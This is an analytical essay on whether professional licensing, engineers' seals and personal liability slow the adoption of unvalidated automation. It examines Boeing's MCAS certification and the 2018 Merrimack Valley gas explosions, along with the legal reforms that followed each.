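# Professional licensing and personal liability as a brake on AI and automation in critical systems

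## What a licence, a signature and personal liability are meant to do

Professional licensing reserves certain kinds of work, such as medicine, nursing, law and engineering, for people who have shown the government that they can do it. In the United States, a state board usually grants the licence, which is legal permission to practise, and can restrict or revoke it. Professionals may also be personally liable if their work injures someone, and may have to pay damages or, in rare cases, go to prison. *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (Machine Design, 2022), by Stuart Walesh, an engineer who campaigns for stricter licensing, sketches the American history. The Supreme Court confirmed the states' broad power over the professions in 1889, and Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907. By 1950 every state had such a law, often passed after a disaster.

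Software now does part of the work in many of these occupations. Some of it is unvalidated automation, which people use without adequate evidence that it works safely in their setting. The company that makes or sells the tool gains from early adoption, and so may the hospital or firm that buys it, but the professional who works with it can lose her career if it fails. That risk may slow the use of unvalidated automation, because few people will sign for work they cannot vouch for. Or the tool may be used anyway because somebody else chose it, and her liability may only determine who takes the blame.

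### Four sanctions, and how a company's liability differs

Losing the licence is a sanction specific to professionals, and engineering has the most explicit texts on it. The state engineering boards belong to a national council, NCEES, which drafts a template statute for legislatures to adopt. The *Model Law* (2023) calls practising engineering a "privilege" and allows a board to reprimand, fine or suspend an engineer, or revoke her licence, for negligence, incompetence or misconduct, even if nobody was hurt. An engineer breaks the rules by signing a drawing that she neither prepared nor supervised. When the board sets a fine, it may consider whether the sum will be a "substantial economic deterrent" and how much the engineer gained by the violation, so deterrence is an open purpose of the scheme.

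Malpractice is negligence by a professional that harms a client or patient, so a malpractice suit needs an injured party. The person suing has to show that the professional fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. A bad outcome alone does not prove this. The remedy is money, and an insurer commonly pays most of it.

Courts and employers can also punish directly. A judge can fine a lawyer for what she files, and a hospital can dismiss a nurse the same week, with no jury and often no injured party. Criminal prosecution is the rarest and gravest sanction. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a professional cannot pass a prison sentence on to an insurer. One sanction can also lead to another. Under the NCEES template, any felony conviction is a ground for discipline, even if it has nothing to do with engineering.

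Product liability, a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product, differs from all of these. The Supreme Court of California set out its two main forms for missing warnings in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024). A patient who sues the maker for negligence must show that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it. Under strict liability she only has to show that the maker did not adequately warn of a risk that the best science of the day had revealed or could have revealed. Either way the company pays and can spread the cost over every unit it sells, and none of its staff loses permission to work. Walesh gives the Ford Pinto, a car with a badly placed fuel tank, as an example of where this can lead. By his account, Ford's engineers learned that $11 a car would remove the explosion risk, and engineers and managers decided that settling the claims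 would be cheaper.

### What the signature certifies, and who never has to sign

A licensed engineer personally certifies a plan or report by marking it with her seal, or stamp. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), the seal certifies that she did the work or had it under her responsible charge, meaning that she had direct control and knowledge of it. The rules set four conditions, all of which she must document: the client's request came to her or her firm; she supervised the preparation and had input before it was complete; she reviewed the final version; and she had the authority to change it and used that authority where necessary.

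Reading through a finished drawing is therefore not enough, whoever or whatever drafted it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) agrees in its position statement *Responsible Charge*, which describes the engineer as active "from conception to completion". Practice is looser. In *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals* (2024), Kevin O'Beirne, an engineer who writes on specifications, recalled a principal of an architecture firm who said he sealed five to ten projects a week, a pace at which real supervision is hard to imagine. The law also varies. Virginia's rules require detailed knowledge of the work and control over its technical decisions, whereas a Maryland appeals court held in 1997 that an architect could stamp a document after reviewing and approving it. A seal is therefore a much stronger safeguard in Virginia than it was under the Maryland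 ruling.

O'Beirne also writes that the design firm keeps the contractual liability and the profit, while the person who seals the work carries individual professional liability, possibly to members of the public she has never met. Most firms promise to defend and indemnify employees who acted in good faith, but they cannot protect them from the licensing board.

Much engineering is done outside this system because most US states have an industrial exemption, which lets companies' own engineers work on the company's products or facilities without a licence. Under *The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, one purpose of licensing is to "fix responsibility for work done", but the act exempts employees who design their company's products, expressly including computer software. The Texas board may still require a seal on particular products where public safety needs it. Walesh dates the campaign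 for such exemptions to about 1940 and finds them in every state except Arkansas and Oklahoma. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts exemptions of varying reach in 53 states and territories. Mark Golden, then the society's executive director, reported in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (2017) that some regard the exemption as a concession made to win industry's consent to licensing.

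Engineers were exempted from licensing on the understanding that their employer would take on the liability in their place. NSPE objects in *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) that exempt engineers do not owe the public the same enforceable duties as licensed ones. This is a large gap for automation, because the people who build a tool are mostly exempt, as were those who built Boeing's MCAS, the flight-control software that company engineers approved on the regulator's behalf.

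In medicine, one rule shifts liability the other way, from the company towards the individual. Under the learned intermediary rule, a maker of prescription drugs or of many medical devices meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. *Using Learned Intermediary* (Rybicki and Sacks, 2025) traces the term to a 1966 federal appeals ruling, *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*. The reasoning is that a doctor, unlike the patient, can weigh a technical warning against that patient's needs. The Supreme Court of California has explained that if the maker warned properly and the doctor failed to pass the warning on, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the maker.

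The maker loses this protection if it did not adequately warn the doctor. Michelle Himes, the patient in the California case, had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy and said the device maker never disclosed a risk of permanent brain damage. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. The court held that she could still win if she proved that he would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment.

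### The professional's private calculation

Suppose a professional is deciding whether to rely on a tool that saves her *b* dollars per case but adds a chance *e* of a harmful error. If an error happens, there is a chance *d* that someone traces it to her, and she then loses *L*, which covers damages, lost earnings and the value of her licence to her. Her expected loss per case is *e* × *d* × *L*. If she cares only about her own money, she will use the tool unchecked only when *b* is larger than that.

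Suppose a tool saves a licensed professional $20 a case but causes one extra harmful error in every 2,000 cases. If she is held responsible for one in ten of those errors and loses $500,000 each time, her expected loss is $500,000 divided by 20,000, or $25 a case. That is more than the $20 she saves, so she declines to use the tool.

Suppose she can check the output for $8 a case and catch four errors in five. Her exposure falls from $25 to $5 and she comes out $7 ahead, so she uses the tool and checks its output. If an insurer then covers 90% of the loss, her exposure without the check is only $2.50. The check would reduce that by $2, so it is no longer worth $8 to her.

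| Her choice (invented figures) | Gain per case, uninsured | Gain per case, insurer pays 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use the tool | $0 | $0 |
| Uses it unchecked | $20 − $25 = −$5 | $20 − $2.50 = $17.50 |
| Uses it and checks | $20 − $8 − $5 = $7 | $20 − $8 − $0.50 = $11.50 |

The $8 check is worthwhile only if it reduces her expected loss by more than $8. It removes four fifths of that expected loss, so with these numbers it is worthwhile only while her own share of the loss is above $200,000, and she stops checking once the insurer covers more than 60%. Malpractice insurance can cover a financial loss but cannot restore the right to practise, so a professional who values that right at more than $200,000 will keep checking however generous her policy is. A statute that moved part of the loss to the vendor would weaken her incentive to check, much as insurance does.

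Personal liability is limited as a brake because it responds to the professional's own loss and hardly at all to the victim's. If each harmful error also costs the injured person $500,000, unchecked use does $250 of harm per case and checked use still does $50, yet she finds checked use worthwhile for a gain of $7. The brake is also limited because only one error in ten has any consequence for her.

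Validation also affects her calculation only through her estimate of *e*. Nobody knows the error rate of an unvalidated tool, so she has to guess or take the vendor's word. If she believes the rate is one in 20,000, she puts her exposure at $2.50 and uses the tool without checking it, even if she has no insurance. She is likely to guess high if she is cautious and low if she is busy or impressed by the tool, and liability does not correct the guess until something goes wrong.

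The most serious weakness of personal liability as a brake is the assumption that the licensed professional decides whether to use a tool. In many workplaces the employer chooses the tool, sets the pace of work and keeps the savings, while the professional bears the liability. She may decide the risk isn't worth taking and still be unable to refuse without resigning. The NCEES rules require licensed engineers to notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, when someone overrules their judgement and so endangers the public, but this duty applies only if someone asked for their judgement.

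### When the blame lands on the nearest person

A person who carries this liability can become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but here the operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. Elish's original examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the press blamed operator error, though the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generators. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. American headlines focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensor fault, which Airbus had already begun to fix.

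Elish also gave a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer was blamed. The technician had no sign of the malfunction beyond patients' reports of pain, and investigators had traced the fault to software before the public heard of it. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in American news coverage, and not about legal liability. The accidents show that a person can face heavy blame for something she had little control over, in which case weighing her personal risk does little to prevent the accident. A handful of famous cases cannot show how often the wrong person is blamed, or whether courts and licensing boards assign blame the way the news does.

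### Three effects to look for, and what would count as a brake

Personal exposure can therefore affect automation in three ways, and a single case may show more than one. Professionals may use the tool less by refusing it, delaying it or confining it to easy cases, as in the first line of sums. The tool may instead spread while people spend more time checking its output, which removes some of the promised saving. Or the blame may move to someone else, through insurance, contract terms, a vendor's warning or an operator who is easy to blame, while deployment and checking go on as before. Adoption figures would show reduced use, and time per case or the share of errors caught would show more checking. Detecting a shift in blame requires looking at who paid and who lost a job.

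When a professional turns down a tool, that is weak evidence that personal liability acts as a brake, because the tool may have been expensive or clumsy, or a regulator may have stood in the way. Better evidence would come from comparing her with people who do similar work without personal liability. Settings that allow this comparison are rare, as the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) noted in *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, but American military medicine is one. Active-duty patients at military hospitals cannot sue over negligent care, while their dependants at the same hospitals can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this difference, together with the closure of base hospitals, which moved patients from military to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. Inpatient spending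 was 5% lower where patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to them.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", and it concerns how much care patients received, with no automation involved. Still, it supports the premise that exposure to liability changes what professionals do. The extra care that liability induced did patients no measurable good, which is a caution for anyone who hopes liability will act as a brake on automation. More checking of an automated tool could likewise protect the checker but catch few errors.

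Nobody has made a similar comparison in engineering, although it seems an obvious place for one because licensed and exempt engineers work in the same country. Walesh, who believes the exemption causes deaths, concedes that the statistical study has "yet to happen" and bases his case on judgement and a list of disasters. The study would be hard to do well because exempt engineers mostly design products, such as cars, and licensed engineers mostly design structures, such as bridges, which fail differently for reasons unrelated to who signed the design.

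## Boeing's MCAS: automation approved by company engineers acting for the regulator

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that pushed the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing employees gave many of the approvals on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. No licensed engineer had to seal the design, so the people who approved MCAS did not have to risk a professional licence.

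MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI. But it was unvalidated automation, because Boeing put it into service without adequate evidence that airline pilots could cope when it went wrong.

### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. The 737 is a 1960s design that sits low, and the previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

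The fullest public account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after receiving some 600,000 pages of records. It judges Boeing and the FAA harshly, but it quotes the internal emails behind those judgements. The new engine position changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In a test turn that the FAA requires, pilots felt the control column go slack where the rules demand a smooth force. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, and when that did not solve the problem, it turned to software.

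MCAS took the angle of attack from a sensor on the side of the aircraft's nose. When the reading was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Every MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between left and right. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down without checking the other sensor.

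The first version of MCAS could do little damage. It acted only at high speed and under a high G-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Slow flight does not normally produce a high G-force, so Boeing dropped that condition, and one bad angle-of-attack reading could now activate the software.

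MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but a few seconds after they stopped, the system would push it down again. The stabiliser can move a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations would use up almost all of that travel.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

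### How a single sensor passed the safety analysis

Aircraft engineers classify possible failures by their consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Failures with worse consequences must be rarer, and FAA guidance holds that the failure of one component should never lead to catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation below the level at which the design would have needed a second sensor. That rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and Boeing recorded about four seconds as the typical reaction.

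Boeing also had a much worse result from November 2012, when one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing included this result in its internal requirements document for MCAS from July 2015 and kept it through six updates up to 2018. It never told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the result, and no rule required it to. One slow reaction does not show how often pilots would be slow, but a test pilot in a simulator is watching for faults, so there was little reason to expect an airline crew that had never heard of MCAS to do better.

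Angle-of-attack sensors also fail fairly often, because they stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment hit them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineer was also an authorised representative, an employee whom Boeing had chosen to approve designs on the FAA's behalf. In June 2016 another email asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That same week a test pilot found MCAS working against him as he tried to trim the aircraft. Someone asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot might fight the software and over time end up with the stabiliser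 badly out of position, which is what happened on both flights that crashed.

### Two crashes, and the pilots' share of the blame

In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain did not record this fix in the log. The following morning, 29 October, a different crew flew the aircraft as Flight 610 and fought more than 20 MCAS activations before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later,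 after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

Some early critics faulted the pilots, as Elish's account of the moral crumple zone would predict. But the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and Boeing had obtained the FAA's permission to remove every reference to MCAS from the pilots' manual. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that manufacturers should not design flawed aircraft and then expect pilots to overcome the flaws. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a federal appeals ruling in the criminal case against Boeing, still attributes the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS, and its summary does not mention the sensor.

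### Following the signatures

The FAA does not have the staff to check every part of an airliner, so it has long let manufacturers' employees make some of the findings for it. Under the older system, it appointed individual employees as designated engineering representatives, judged their qualifications, dealt with them directly and could withdraw their appointments.

In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA, and Boeing has operated under it since 2009. The FAA authorises the company, and at the time of the MAX the company chose and supervised the employees who signed for the regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, published between the second crash and the aircraft's return to service, notes that Congress had backed the system and that Europe uses similar ones. It also describes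 the conflict between safety and the commercial pressure to deliver aircraft.

Boeing also paid the designees under the earlier system, so they were never fully independent, but the FAA appointed them by name and Boeing could not take away their authority. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an authorised representative depended on Boeing for both the job and the authority to sign.

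No state law required an engineer's seal on MCAS, because Boeing designed the MAX in Washington State, which has an industrial exemption. Federal law did not require one either. An airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of its design, but the FAA does not make that depend on a state engineering licence. An authorised representative's signature certified that a design met the FAA's regulations, not that the signatory had directed the work from the start.

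The representatives were supposed to act for the FAA and the flying public. At a meeting in May 2013, Boeing employees on the programme worried that stressing that MCAS was new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The minutes, which one of them emailed on 7 June, record a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system and to keep using its name internally. The employees agreed to check the plan with an authorised representative, who concurred. The motive was partly commercial. Boeing had set a design objective that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX with no more than 16 hours of training and no time in a simulator, and an entry in its compliance database recorded a complaint that each new "buzzword" cost airlines money through changed manuals and training.

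Boeing replied to the committee that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that they disclosed its existence and that the speed trim label was technically accurate, and it notes that no senior official attended the meeting. It objects that they gave MCAS too little emphasis. FAA staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on unusual features of the MAX, and none was about MCAS. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification concluded that the FAA would probably have written one if its technical staff had known the details.

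By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, after sending back a draft for corrections. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own work, and a draft report found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules.

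On the morning of 30 March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the more powerful version of MCAS. The House committee interviewed Teal in 2020 and found that when he approved the design he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. About three hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA to ask it to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

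### The one person put on trial

Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged over the MAX. He was a pilot who worked on manuals and training, and he had neither designed MCAS nor approved its design. A federal grand jury in Texas indicted him in October 2021. Prosecutors said he learned in a simulator session in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed, and kept this from the FAA officials who decide how much training pilots need. He had written to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. The alleged fraud was against the airlines that bought the aircraft, so the trial jury was not deciding who had caused the deaths.

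The judge threw out two of the six counts before trial, and in March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner of the remaining four, all for wire fraud. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the change and that the government wanted a scapegoat. The acquittal means that the jury had a reasonable doubt, but it does not prove that he knew nothing. Forkner partly fits Elish's description, since he had little control over the software and was the employee closest to the regulator. However, he was accused of concealing something, while the operators she describes were blamed for failing to control a machine.

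No engineer or executive has been convicted. The closest to a personal penalty was the $1 million that Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid in 2022 to settle a civil complaint that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety. Shareholders also sued the directors for neglecting safety, and insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports the dismissal of a later shareholder suit against current and former directors and officers over the 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

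### The case against the company

Boeing itself came close to a conviction. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department charged the company in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, on the basis that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which Boeing admitted the facts and prosecutors agreed to hold off while the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for the airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

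In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024. He objected to its terms for an outside monitor, including the small role they gave the court. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement, which put the cost to Boeing at about $1.1 billion, and asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

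O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, saying he had no authority to refuse even though the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene, and it turned them down on 31 March 2026. The court held that their objections to the 2021 agreement were moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. It also held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of a dismissal. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer objected that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case in May 2026, which left the Supreme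 Court as the only higher court the families could ask. The department can still bring the charge back if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

Boeing is still paying victims' families. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, reported in September that families were about to receive money from a second fund of $444.5 million. The two funds total $944.5 million, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Juries can award far more. In August a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of one Ethiopian Airlines passenger (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*, 2026).

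These large sums may make Boeing more careful in future, but they could not slow MCAS because they all came after the crashes. Almost all of the money came from the company or its insurers. The regulators' grounding order stopped the automation. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with an MCAS that compares both sensors, acts once for each event and lets the pilots overpower it, much like the tanker's version.

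### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but added oversight and protection for the people who sign. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of a design company's ODA unit individually, which restores part of the older system. It must also assign safety advisers whom members can talk to directly. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a member's work for the FAA, for example by threats or harassment, can face a civil penalty. The FAA may not delegate findings that depend on how pilots will react until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, such as the four-second response.

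The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement on these matters for a manufacturer can be fined, and if that person holds an airline transport pilot certificate, the FAA must revoke it. This licensing sanction applies to pilots in Forkner's position, but an engineer who makes the same false statement has no equivalent licence to lose, because Congress did not require one. By contrast, Massachusetts had removed a licensing exemption for gas engineers two years earlier, after a fatal disaster.

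The new protections have limits. The act set up an expert panel to examine ODA at companies such as Boeing. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish a member through pay and through the ranking that decides who is laid off first.

### Would licensing have stopped MCAS?

Supporters of licensing argue that licensed engineers owe the public a duty that an employer cannot waive, and that their livelihood depends on meeting it. The best evidence for this view is that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor, and so could not honestly have claimed responsible charge of it. The engineer who asked about that sensor in 2015 had no specific obligation to go to the FAA, whereas a licensed engineer must report being overruled on a danger to the public.

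That duty would probably not have applied here, because nobody overruled the engineers who raised concerns. Their colleagues reassured them, in one case with a wrong answer about what the software did. A personal stake works only on someone who believes there is a risk, and the colleague who wrote that he did not think the problem was a safety issue presumably meant it.

Knowledge was also badly split. The simulator result was in one document, the sensor question was in an email, and the decision about the manual rested with a pilot who may not have heard of the redesign. Requiring each specialist to seal their own part of the work would not have brought this knowledge together. Each specialist could also have argued that they met the standard of care, because the four-second assumption came from federal guidance and the FAA found no breach of its rules. A licensing board would have struggled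 to discipline an engineer for using the regulator's own figure.

Pressure from the employer would also have remained. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over undue pressure on members of its ODA unit, in a matter unrelated to the Lion Air crash, and it rejected the company's response. The authorised representative who accepted the 2013 plan already had a public duty on paper. Supporters of licensing can fairly answer that he had no licence to lose and no outside board to fear. They can also say that a mandatory seal gives an engineer a power that an adviser lacks, because the project cannot lawfully proceed without it. FAA managers were able to certify the MAX's rudder cable design over the objections of at least 18 agency officials, including 13 technical experts, because those objections were only advice. But if one engineer refuses to sign, a company can usually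 look for another who will.

Licensed engineers have made comparable mistakes. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a connection, and the drawings went out under an engineer's seal although nobody at the firm had calculated whether the connection would hold. Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers. In 2018 the licensed engineer responsible for a new footbridge in Miami left a message for state officials saying its cracks were not a safety concern. The bridge collapsed two days later and killed six people. These cases show that requiring an engineer's seal does not prevent every error, but they cannot show how many errors it does prevent, since disasters that engineers avert rarely make the news.

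Licensing on its own would therefore probably not have stopped MCAS. A narrower rule might have, if it had required one named person with access to the test results to sign for the whole function and state in writing how it behaves when a sensor fails. The same person would then have seen the single sensor, the ten-second reaction and the repeated activation before March 2017. The protection would come mainly from requiring the signer to know the design, and the FAA could impose such a rule without a state licensing board.

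## The Merrimack Valley gas explosions: engineers' sign-off made compulsory after a disaster

In December 2018 Massachusetts began to require a licensed engineer's seal on risky gas work, a step Congress did not take for aircraft after the MAX crashes. The state passed the law in response to fires and explosions three months earlier in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston, where automatic pressure regulators had sent high-pressure gas into a low-pressure network. The regulators were simple devices, not AI. Like MCAS, they worked as designed but responded to a reading that no longer described the system they controlled.

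### How a dead pipe opened the valves

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, reconstructed the failure in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource, ran a low-pressure network there that dated from the early 1900s. In such a network, gas in the street mains is at nearly the same pressure as gas in a kitchen stove, so houses don't need their own regulators. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound. Each station had two regulators, the second as a backup. A small pipe called a sensing line connected each regulator to the main, so that the regulator opened when the pressure in the main fell and closed when it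 rose.

On 13 September 2018, a crew in Lawrence was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Shortly before 4 p.m., the workers closed the valves on a pipe that joined the two mains, which cut the old one off from the network. The sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station, half a mile to the south, still ran to the old main. As pressure in the old main fell, the station's two regulators opened wider to restore it, until both were fully open. The extra gas went into the new main, where neither regulator could detect it. The backup regulator failed at the same time as the first because both measured pressure in the old main.

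NiSource's controllers in Columbus, Ohio, received a high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m. but could not operate the network remotely. At about 4:30 a technician at the station heard a large volume of gas rushing through and turned the regulators down. At 5:19 an employee measured 2.5 pounds per square inch at a house near the works, about five times the normal pressure.

Most of the damage came from fires that started at gas appliances, though several homes exploded. An 18-year-old man died when a chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Twenty-two people went to hospital, and seven more firefighters had minor injuries. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave. Columbia Gas cut off 10,894 customers and took until mid-December to reconnect most of them.

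### Who had signed the plan

The work plan was at fault. It told the crew to abandon the old main but did not include moving the sensing lines first. The crew had followed its instructions, and tests after the accident found nothing wrong with the regulators. The field engineer who wrote the plan had about a year's experience when he took on the project in 2015. He had an engineering degree and a trainee certificate, but not enough experience to sit the licensing exam. He relied largely on the company's digital maps, which did not show sensing lines. Information about the lines was on paper in the operations centre where he worked, and the technicians who maintained the regulators knew much of it from memory.

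Columbia Gas did review the plan. Engineering and construction staff signed one review in March 2016 and a second in January 2017, which they signed again that December. The regulator technicians' department had only an optional signature line and never signed. The construction leader who signed all three times had emailed that department in October 2016 to say that the lines would eventually have to move. The recipient later left the company, and nobody turned the email into a work order.

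NiSource partly blamed the city for suspending the project for more than a year, during which nearly all the project's staff changed. The NTSB rejected this, reasoning that the plan had never included moving the lines and would have caused the same accident two years earlier. That is not quite certain, because some of the 2016 staff knew about the lines and might have moved them without a written instruction.

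NiSource had also warned its staff in writing, after a crew in Kentucky narrowly missed a sensing line in 2014, that cutting off such a line could lead to a "catastrophic event". The field engineer had taken training on that notice. But the notice required precautions only for digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away. The NTSB had investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977.

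Massachusetts had an industrial exemption that covered utilities, so no licensed engineer had to seal the plan. Two licensed engineers, the local leader of field engineering and the director of the department, still signed off on the project, but they signed as managers and neither was in responsible charge. The local leader told investigators that he did not look at every step of every project, and the director said that he reviewed routine work at a higher level. Their licences gave the public no protection in this case, so any benefit of a compulsory seal must come from the duty of responsible charge that goes with it.

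### From recommendation to law in 47 days

On 14 November 2018, in *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end the exemption for public utilities and require a seal on their engineering drawings. Six days later, Governor Charlie Baker sent the legislature *House No. 4979* (2018), a bill that cited the recommendation. He signed it on 31 December as an emergency law, with immediate effect.

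The law is narrower than the NTSB's recommendation. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 148* requires a seal only on plans for gas companies, and only for work that the Department of Public Utilities decides could pose a material risk to public safety. Electricity companies remained exempt.

The department took nearly three years to decide which work was risky enough to require an engineer's sign-off. It sent the gas companies its *Guidance Regarding New Pipeline Safety Law* (2019) within days of the law's signing, and published a draft rule in October 2019 in its *Interlocutory Order and Straw Proposal on Professional Engineer Regulations* (2019). It adopted the final version in September 2021 in its *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2021). A licensed engineer must now prepare or directly supervise the plans for any "complex project", such as a main with two or more connections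 to existing pipes. The engineer must understand that company's network and ensure that the plan sets out an adequate sequence of construction steps.

The Lawrence project had at least a dozen such connections, so it would have needed a seal. The duty to check the sequence also addresses the mistake that caused the accident, abandoning the main before moving the lines. A similar rule might have caught the flaws in MCAS.

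The rule did not move all the responsibility to the engineer. A trade association of engineering firms pointed out that the standard of care requires an engineer to use professional skill, not to guarantee a perfect plan. It asked the department to soften the gas companies' duties to match. The department refused, so a company must still ensure for itself that sealed plans are accurate and complete.

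### The gas companies' objections

In January 2019, before the final rule, NiSource began requiring a seal on complex projects at all its companies. It exempted routine extensions and standard emergency replacements, telling the NTSB that there were potentially so many of these that sealing them all would cause too much delay.

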